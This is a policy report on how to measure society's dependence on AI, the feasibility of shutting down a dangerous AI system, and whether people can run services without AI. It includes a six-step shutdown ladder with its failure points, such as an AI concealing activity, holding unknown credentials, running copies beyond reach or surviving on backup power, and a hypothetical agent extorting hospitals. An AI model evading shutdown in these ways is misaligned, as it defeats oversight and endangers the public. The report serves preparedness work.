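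The most recent study is *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026. Drawing on a year of research into AI and American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and point out that those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They consider the stakes higher now. A bank's faulty AI might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

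Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would deepen dependence and leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They recommend that governments and companies apply established technology resilience practices to AI now, because fixing problems or going back later may be prohibitively expensive. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI itself runs on.

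Pendleton and colleagues' argument about timing is plausible, but it is a forecast. A good test would be to measure how long utilities need to return to manual operation. If the forecast is right, that time should rise every year as experienced staff leave. If it stays flat while AI use grows, operators are keeping their ability to run services manually, and the option to regain control is not disappearing as quickly as forecast.

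### What official figures exist?

Finance has the best data on dependence on AI, and the United Kingdom has some of the most detailed. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. The Financial Stability Board highlights the survey's finding that third parties implemented 33 per cent of AI uses, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. It also notes that the three most common model providers made up 44 per cent of those the firms named, up from 18 per cent.

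Third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that matter most to firms in the next survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), as reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24 per cent of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. Firms in that position may well not know whether two of their products share a model.

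In 2024, firms rated about 16 per cent of their third-party AI uses as highly material. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 53 per cent from 2026, because the later figure is a share of important systems. The 2026 sample was also small, with about 100 firms completing the whole questionnaire, and the survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted. Firms that know little about their own AI might be the least likely to answer.

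Some evidence is also reassuring. In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. The Financial Stability Board likewise found banks more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for back-office work. British finance probably relies heavily on AI but does not yet depend critically on it for most decisions. However, these surveys don't show how long a bank could operate with its AI switched off.

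Other countries have less detailed data. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most collected data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Authorities that asked which AI services were critical tended to rely on the firms' own judgement. Firms also applied basic categories differently. Some called a model they had bought and then modified "third-party", while others called it "internally developed". The most frequently published source the Board discusses is a US Census Bureau survey released every two weeks, which covers only whether businesses use AI to produce goods and services and whether they plan to within six months.

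The Board has since published guidance for firms, releasing the final version in October 2026, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026). The consultation draft covered supply chains, concentration and business continuity, but it only listed good practices that firms may adopt, so it doesn't require any bank to calculate a restoration time.

Outside finance, the evidence is much thinner. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how many businesses use AI, how often, what they spend and how important they consider the tools. But a business that calls AI "very important" may still be able to manage without it for a month. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that companies are adopting AI in industrial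 systems such as power plants faster than they are monitoring its security. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security firm, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Energy, health and transport regulators do not appear to publish anything comparable to the British figures on financial firms' AI suppliers.

| Figure | Who collects it? |
|---|---|
| Share of organisations using AI | Many governments and regulators, mostly by survey |
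| Share of important AI systems that come from outside suppliers | British financial regulators, by voluntary survey |
| Concentration among suppliers | British financial regulators, by voluntary survey |
| Which products share an underlying model | Apparently nobody, across a whole sector |
| Time to switch between AI services | The Financial Stability Board proposes it, but found little sign that authorities study substitutes in depth |
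| Maximum tolerable outage and restoration time without AI | Apparently nobody, across a whole sector |

The most important figures for this measure are missing. Individual operators may have some of them in their emergency plans, so a regulator could start by asking for those plans.

### Is AI any different from electricity?

One objection is that people can depend completely on a technology without losing control of it. Modern societies could not give up electricity, and hospitals, water companies and banks would all fail the same test in a long enough power cut, but nobody thinks humanity has lost control of electricity.

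The reply is right that dependence alone is not loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about delegation, since people who delegate may still keep real decision rights, alternatives to switch to and institutions that can change the arrangement. Society cannot do without electricity, yet people keep all three. Engineers can disconnect a faulty power station and draw on others, and a government can replace a utility's managers. Dependence on AI could be just as manageable if people could replace a faulty model with a sound one within the maximum tolerable outage.

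The comparison with electricity has limits, though. People might have to withdraw many AI systems at once if those systems shared a flaw that made their decisions dangerous, a problem electricity can't have because it doesn't make decisions. A faulty AI system can also go on producing plans that look normal, whereas a power cut is obvious within a second. Finally, AI might replace the engineers who repair the grid, which electricity did not do.

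The disagreement depends largely on whether different models tend to have the same flaws. If they don't, a society with many interchangeable models could be about as secure as one with many power stations, and the share of functions that would fail after the loss of one model matters more. If they do, because developers train them on similar data in similar ways, the share that would fail without any advanced AI matters more. The Financial Stability Board has warned that similar training data and designs can make models' outputs move together in financial markets. Nobody yet knows how many dangerous flaws the leading models have in common, so regulators would need both figures.

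## Could a dangerous AI system be stopped, and how would exercises show it?

A society that could easily manage without an AI system still has to be able to switch it off. Although somebody always owns the computers it runs on, a shutdown may depend on several organisations acting in turn, and any of them could be slow, unwilling or unsure of its legal powers. The best test is an exercise in which these organisations try to carry out a shutdown.

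### Six steps to stop a system

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab identify who in the United States would have to act to stop a dangerous AI system. They describe six escalating responses, ending with cutting off the electricity, which they consider the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who must act | What could stand in the way |
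|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer and the company using the system | Nobody is watching closely enough, or the system conceals its activity |
| 2. Disconnect the system from networks and revoke its credentials | The developer and the cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
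| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and firms that rent out data centre space | Many private firms must all comply, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, the grid operator and the government | The site has backup power, or the system is using computers outside US jurisdiction |

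The developer knows the system and takes part in each of the first three steps. The last three depend on outsiders, who may never have heard of the system and may have contracts that require them to keep it running.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer cannot shut the agent down, because the licence gives it no operational control over the adapted version or the hardware.

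The imaginary case deliberately involves a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. The harm in this case is serious, but a utility's lawyers would probably still want to know which law allows it to disconnect a paying customer.

Cutting the power also helps only if the system cannot quickly restart elsewhere, and Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents can. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system could be running in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those where it could have been trained.

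### Why cutting the power is slow

Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. Legislators didn't write those rules for a world in which events inside one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic option would be to go through the courts.

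Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order, including difficulty physically locating the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. An order might therefore arrive late, name the wrong building, or cut grid power to a building that keeps running on backup power.

The evidence is strongest for backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, has reported three such events in Virginia since 2024. The largest began on the morning of 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service. Data centres responded by disconnecting from the grid and switching to backup generation. This removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand without warning, nearly 4 per cent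 of what PJM was supplying. The other two events, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts each.

Backup power can also keep data centres running for hours. In the 2024 event, about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours, Power Magazine reports, citing a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The law firm Holland & Hart puts the number of data centres involved at 60. Equipment inside the data centres was set to keep them on backup power until someone reconnected them by hand. The operators wanted this protection, but it means a government that cut the grid connection might wait hours for the computers to stop.

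These events also show that disconnecting many data centres at once can disturb the power grid. When the demand disappeared in July 2026, voltage and frequency on the grid rose, and PJM took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. The grid had no significant reliability problems, but large swings in voltage and frequency can damage equipment, so a government planning to cut off a whole cluster of data centres would need to involve the grid operator.

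American officials already use emergency powers to move data centres off the grid. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators in July 2026 so that residents could run their air conditioning. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October order authorised a power distributor to do the same with its largest customers if necessary. Both measures were meant to save grid electricity while the computers kept working, so an order to stop an AI system would have to cover the generators too.

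*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several bills on stopping AI that Congress is considering. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have the government's standards institute develop standards for controlling AI agents. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act would strengthen the third step of the ladder, but it might do little in the case of the adapted agent, because the original developer has no way to shut it down.

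*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, according to The Future Society, a policy organisation. China may be better prepared, but including AI incidents in a plan doesn't show how long its officials would need to stop a dangerous system.

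### What rehearsals have found

The exercises published so far have mostly been discussions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thoroughly documented series, four two-hour sessions that RAND ran using the same scenario. In each session, different participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. They first had to respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

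All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could. The players didn't know which systems were in use across the country or which were most at risk. They expected to need help from the companies that made the systems, some of them foreign, but were unsure how to organise it. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case attackers had compromised the software. Two groups also worried about security and civil rights if so many products had such switches.

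The groups also had trouble deciding what to do before they knew who was responsible. Players wanted to mobilise against China if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help in locking down networks if an AI agent had, and they could hardly do both. Such uncertainty would slow a real response even if every off switch worked. A few measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense whoever was to blame, and officials could agree on those in advance.

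These results are informed opinion about how hard a shutdown would be, because nobody in any of the sessions tried to switch off a real machine. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and one group had one official and 11 analysts.

Other exercises found similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 simulation in Washington in which participants played American agencies and foreign governments. They had to deal with a possible loss of control at an AI lab, ambiguous intelligence, signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case. The institute also found a gap in how people understood the consequences of losing control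 of AI.

The US cyber defence agency CISA has also held two tabletop exercises with industry and foreign partners. More than 50 experts attended the first, a four-hour session in June 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). Participants mainly practised sharing information and coordinating a response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for such incidents. That should help with the early steps of the ladder, but it offers little evidence about the last three.

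Somani and colleagues recommended that AI developers write clear protocols for escalating an incident and rehearse them regularly, though they did not run an exercise themselves. They also warned that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it. A company that carried out a shutdown perfectly could therefore still act too late.

The companies have begun rehearsing in private. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Their scenarios involve damage to banking, communications, power or water, and many people in the industry reportedly expect such an event within six to 12 months. Planning for the aftermath is sensible, but it is not practice for a shutdown, and outsiders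 can learn little from exercises whose results stay inside the company.

### Are these scenarios just scaremongering?

Some critics distrust scenario exercises in general. Sean Lawson's *The Day After 2* (2026) argues that AI companies are repeating a script from thirty years of American cybersecurity debates. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only a disaster, or the fear of one, will persuade Washington to act. Journalists then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

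Lawson traces the "day after" idea to a 1983 television film about nuclear war. RAND turned it into a planning method in the 1990s, and in the scenario for a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson observes that in the actual war between the United States and Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He suspects that the companies' exercises are partly marketing aimed at Congress, but he accepts that planning for emergencies is important and that political scientists have been making wargames more rigorous.

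His criticism also applies to the RAND sessions, because Smith and colleagues used the same "day after" method and deliberately emphasised loss of control. Four games that end with AI agents out of control don't show that this outcome is likely. But the players didn't know which machines they could shut down, and an exercise can expose that kind of gap even if its scenario never happens.

Lawson's objection is a reason for exercises to measure more and rely less on drama. If an agency reported that it took six hours to reach the right person at a data centre, that finding would be useful whether the exercise simulated a global AI revolt or a faulty billing program.

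### Results worth publishing

Four results would show how well a shutdown exercise went:

1. **Time from alarm to authorised order.** The clock starts when a credible warning first reaches someone responsible for the system, and stops when a person with the authority to order a shutdown does so.
2. **Time from order to confirmed stop.** This ends when evidence from outside the system, such as the power its computers are drawing, shows that it is no longer running.
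3. **Share of running copies located.** This is the number of copies the responders found, divided by the number that were really running.
4. **Steps that failed.** This is a list of what went wrong, where, and who was supposed to act.

Suppose the port with the AI scheduler holds a surprise test at 3:00 on a Sunday morning. The duty officer has an old telephone number for the harbour master, who doesn't give the shutdown order until 4:30. A technician switches off the two copies on the port's list within a minute, but a third copy on the supplier's test server keeps sending instructions to the cranes until someone finds it at 7:10. It took 90 minutes to get the order and another 160 to stop every copy. When the staff carried out the order, they had located two of the three copies, or 67 per cent. The delays came from the contact list and the inventory of copies. Switching off the listed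 copies took only one of the 250 minutes, so a faster switch would have made almost no difference.

The first result is timed from the alarm, so an organisation could improve it by not declaring an alarm until a committee had met. Both times also leave out the period before the alarm when the fault went unnoticed, which lasts several weeks in the case Colgan and colleagues imagine.

An average shutdown time can leave out the worst results. If eight shutdowns take 20 minutes each and staff give up on two others after four hours, the average for completed shutdowns is 20 minutes. It is more honest to report that eight out of ten succeeded within an hour. Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm would grow. It may be fast enough for a scheduler that slowly makes worse plans, but too slow for trading systems that can do their damage in minutes.

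The share of copies located is the hardest of the four to calculate, because in a real emergency nobody knows the true total. In an exercise, the organisers can start a known number of harmless copies themselves and see how many the responders find. Outside exercises, investigators could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total:

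$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of copies each team finds and $m$ is the number on both lists. If one team finds 40 copies from billing records, another finds 30 from network traffic, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Between them the teams have found 46, or 92 per cent, so about four are probably still missing. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams tend to miss the same copies, such as those on private computers, the estimate will be too low and the share located will look too high.

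The list of failed steps is probably the most useful result for the people who have to fix them, but it could also help an attacker. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the times, the share located and the general type of failure, and give the details to a regulator.

### How much does each kind of exercise prove?

| Type of exercise | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Missing plans, unclear authority and disagreements about when to act | Nobody switches anything off, so it gives no reliable times |
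| Announced live test | Whether the off switch works, and how fast prepared staff can use it | Staff can prepare and managers can choose a quiet day |
| Unannounced live test | How people and equipment perform on an ordinary day or night | It can cause real disruption, so organisations will run few of them |

Discussion exercises are still the only practical way to explore some problems, including a war scare during a shutdown. Their findings are most convincing when they reveal a weakness in the plan. If senior officials cannot say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, that authority is unlikely to be clear in a real emergency. But even if they all agree on who would do it, that person may not have a working telephone number for the site.

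If an organisation fails an announced live test, that is strong evidence that it isn't ready to shut down a dangerous AI system, since its staff knew what was coming. Passing mainly shows that a shutdown is possible under good conditions.

Unannounced tests come closest to a real emergency, but they carry risks. Services that use the system have to cope while it is off, and staff who believe the emergency is real may take drastic measures. A few people therefore need to know about the test and be able to call it off. To limit disruption, an organisation could raise a false alarm without warning at a random hour, time how long it takes to get an authorised shutdown order, and end the test there. It could then measure the time from order to confirmed stop during planned maintenance.

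Even a long run of successful tests leaves some doubt about whether the next shutdown would work. An organisation whose shutdowns fail a quarter of the time would still pass ten independent tests in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The conditions should also vary between tests, because ten successes on weekday mornings are weak evidence that a shutdown would work on a public holiday.

No government or AI company appears to have published all four results from a live shutdown test. Companies could start with the second, third and fourth steps of the ladder, using a harmless system on computers they control. Forced network disconnection and power cuts are harder to rehearse because they would also affect other customers in a shared data centre. The three events in Virginia were accidental tests of cutting the power, and the data centres involved switched to backup power instead of stopping.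 Government lawyers could test the legal route by bringing a mock application for a shutdown order before a retired judge one night and timing how long it takes to get a signature.

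## Could people keep essential services running without AI?

Switching off a dangerous AI system solves little if the people who relied on it can't do its work. A fallback exercise tests whether they can by running the service without the AI. Many hospitals already rehearse computer failures by using paper records for a few hours. These drills show whether staff can find the forms and pass on test results by hand, but unless the AI that reads scans is also off, they don't show whether doctors can still read scans without it.

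### What should a fallback exercise measure?

A fallback exercise should produce five results:

1. Output retained: the work staff complete without AI, as a share of the work that needs doing.
2. Error rate: the share of that work they get wrong.
3. Staff needed: the number of people it takes to bring the service up to an acceptable level.
4. Time to acceptable service: how long they take to get there.
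5. Endurance: how long they can keep it up.

In a good test, the usual staff lose access to the AI without notice while handling a real workload. To protect the public, organisers can give these staff only some of the work. They can also leave the AI running where only a supervisor can see its output, so the supervisor can step in before a mistake hurts anyone.

A hypothetical emergency call centre takes 50 calls an hour. It employs 17 dispatchers, with four on each shift, and uses an AI system to help them choose which ambulance to send. Five of the dispatchers learned the job before the centre adopted the AI. Without the AI, each of those five can handle 12 calls an hour, while each of the other 12 dispatchers can handle only four.

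The manager announces a one-hour drill for Tuesday morning and puts four veterans on duty. They handle 48 of the 50 calls, which is above the centre's minimum of 90 per cent. But an ordinary shift has one veteran and three newer dispatchers, who together could handle only 24. The manager can't put veterans on every shift, because filling four posts day and night takes 17 people working 40 hours a week. Even if all 17 dispatchers worked 60-hour weeks and never tired, they would handle only 77 per cent of the calls.

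| Result | One-hour drill with veterans | Two weeks with the usual shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Output retained | 96 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| Error rate | No errors in 48 calls | 3 per cent |
| Staff needed per shift | 4 veterans | 10 (1 veteran and 9 newer dispatchers) |
| Time to acceptable service | Immediate | Never reached |
| Endurance | Unknown beyond one hour | None at an acceptable level |

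An hour is also too short to measure the error rate. A team that mishandles 3 per cent of calls still has a 23 per cent chance of handling 48 calls without a mistake.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that detects suspected growths during the examination. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

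Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain.

AI may not have caused the whole fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The mix of patients also changed, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Even with the AI on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations. Perhaps they had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or perhaps busier clinics and different patients lowered detection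 both with and without AI. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before. Budzyń and colleagues later called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

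The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish result is a better guide to the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian result to the months that follow. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss among experienced doctors, since its confidence interval extends to a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent. The Norwegian doctors also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

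Other medical evidence is sparse. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady, although the doctors' added experience could have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called the result reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

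All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves while AI flagged things for them. This was a much smaller change than the one at the port with the AI scheduler, where the planners stopped planning altogether.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) cite simulator research in which 38 to 44 per cent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, meaning they lost track of what was happening to the aircraft. They also write that pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. But Haslbeck and Hoermann, whose work they cite for this, write in their title that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills", which is nearly the opposite. So it's unclear which skills fade first. Park and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to fly by hand more often when their workload is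 low.

New staff may never learn the skill. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions then scored 17 per cent lower than other students on an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not fall behind. How a service uses AI could therefore matter as much as how often it does.

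### What have outages shown?

The overlapping AI outages of early September 2026 were too short to test fallbacks properly. Claude and ChatGPT had problems at the same time for only about an hour and a half, according to Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT. Most people can put off a task for an afternoon, so although Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world didn't stop, this doesn't show that people could have done their tasks without AI.

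Cloud and network failures can do more damage, even when AI isn't involved. In October 2026, a power problem disrupted Google's cloud services in London for hours. Customers of the digital bank Revolut had trouble paying by card and withdrawing cash, while Royal Mail's deliveries continued as normal, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. The following month, a faulty router in Arkansas disrupted aircraft communications and radar data, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. Airlines can safely ground aircraft during an outage, but hospitals and water companies have to keep operating.

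Longer interruptions are more informative. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study 36,000 users of the software platform GitHub. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports that experienced programmers were about as productive as before, though slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that a sudden ban is a cleaner test than comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, because everyone loses access at once. But some programmers may have evaded this ban, others may never have used ChatGPT, and nobody had been using it for more than a few months. The study is therefore useful as a baseline from 2023, but it is a poor guide to how programmers would cope now.

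Researchers have since shown that longer tests are practical. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI for one day or two weeks. The experiment was about their social lives, but an employer could use the same design to test how well people work without AI. However, the experiment only included people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. An employer would also have to include people who would turn down that offer, since they probably include anyone whose job has become impossible without AI.

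### Could the loss become irreversible?

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI and relearn them. Let $H$ be human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and let $D$ be the share of tasks people delegate to AI. Skill then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D.$$

The first term represents learning, which happens only on the tasks people still do themselves, $1-D$, and slows as they approach full competence. Learning also depends on how much skill they already have, because people build new skills on old ones and learn from colleagues. The small number $\varepsilon$ represents what they could relearn through education or training even if nobody still had the skill. The second term represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speeds of learning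 and forgetting.

Park and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.02 per week from the Polish colonoscopy study and 0.002 per month from the research on pilots. If people delegated everything, skill would halve in about 35 weeks at the first rate and 29 years at the second. Both estimates are rough. The first extrapolates from a three-month fall that may have had other causes. The second treats 38 per cent of pilots failing a test as if pilots had lost 38 per cent of their skill on average.

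Recovery is slowest when skill ($H$) is close to zero. If people stop using AI altogether, $D$ is 0 and only the learning term remains. With the model's standard values ($\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$), skill grows by 0.0005 per unit of time at $H = 0$, but about 25 times as fast at $H = 0.5$. Getting back to half of full competence takes about 21 time units when skill starts at a quarter, 42 when it starts at a tenth and 92 when it starts at zero.

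Park and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries to regain it. They put recovery from zero at about 2,000 units in one passage and 77.8 in another. The equation gives centuries only if each unit lasts more than two years. If a unit is a month, 92 units is less than eight years. The model also doesn't include outside help, such as hiring port planners from a country that still trains them. But eight years would be too long to wait for clean water, and hiring abroad only works if other countries haven't lost the same skill.

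In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, $K$, exceeds their own and when others around them are delegating more. As they lose skill, they have more reason to delegate, and so lose still more skill. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at $K = 0.85$, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The proposed threshold of about 0.85 is where a small improvement in AI causes the largest drop in human skill. It isn't a date after which recovery is impossible, and it ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 under different assumptions.

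They calculate $K$ by dividing an AI model's scores on four benchmarks by those of human experts. By that measure, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and a model from 2025 scored 0.96. If benchmark scores were a good guide to what people delegate at work, many professions should by now be losing their skills rapidly. Fallback exercises could test whether this is happening.

So far the evidence concerns the model's decay rates, not its threshold. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ that reproduced a single observed decline, so the model was almost certain to fit. They then compared the model with mathematics scores from the international PISA tests in 15 countries, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was close, but each round of PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds, so falling scores mean that pupils learned less than earlier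 pupils did, not that anyone lost skills. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that testing it would take long studies of how skill changes as AI improves and after people stop using it.

Their simulations also suggest that practice helps. With $K$ at 0.9, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI "preserves 92% more capability" than no required practice, but that only raises capability from 0.16 to 0.31 of full competence. To keep more than half, people had to practise two days in every five. Frequent AI failures had a similar effect, because they forced people to practise. If these results are roughly right, running a port by hand one day a month would be far too little practice.

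### Tracking retained capacity

The most useful indicator to come out of fallback exercises would be retained capacity, the share of necessary work that people can do to an acceptable standard without AI:

$$C(t) = \frac{\text{acceptable work completed without AI at time } t}{\text{work that needs doing at time } t},$$

where $t$ is the time since the AI went off. An operator could report it after an hour, a day and two weeks, and repeat the exercise every year. In the call centre, retained capacity after an hour might stay at 96 per cent for a decade if the manager always picked veterans, while the two-week figure fell from 95 per cent to 50. The two-week figure is the one to watch if an investigation into a dangerous model could take that long. Operators should measure it against the current workload.

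Retained capacity falls only once people have left or lost their skills, so regulators also need a component that gives earlier warning, such as the number and ages of the people who can still do the work. Suppose a neighbouring call centre also needs 17 dispatchers who can work without AI. It has 24 and would pass a two-week test today. But ten of them are over 60 and will retire within five years, leaving 14. By tracking ages, regulators would see the shortfall while there is still time to train three replacements and there are still veterans to teach them. The count should include only people who have recently shown they can do the job without AI.

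Services can collect much of this information without staging an emergency. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off. They argue that shifting doctors' attention to other tasks is unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors would need if the AI failed or misled them. The Polish centres' alternating days would give doctors practice and produce a steady record of their unaided work. A single hospital's record would still be noisy. Even four centres together, with more than 600 examinations in each period, could only estimate the fall in detection as between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so regulators would need to pool results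 from many hospitals to spot a gradual decline.

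## How far is AI from running without human labour?

People's bargaining position depends both on how well they could manage without AI and on how well AI could manage without them. At present, people build the data centres, repair the power stations that supply them and run the plants that make the chips. If enough of these workers refused to work, AI systems would eventually stop, even if every off switch had failed.

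How quickly people could stop AI by refusing to work depends on who refuses. If power station staff walked out, data centres would probably be running on backup generators within days. If chip workers walked out, the chips already installed would keep running, and AI computing capacity would shrink only as they wore out. Refusing to work could also do serious harm, since a power station strike would black out hospitals too.

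AI systems that depend on people might still disobey them. Plantation owners depended entirely on the labour of the people they enslaved, yet controlled them for generations. A measure of how much AI needs human workers therefore gives only an upper limit on the leverage people could use.

### What counts as self-sufficient AI?

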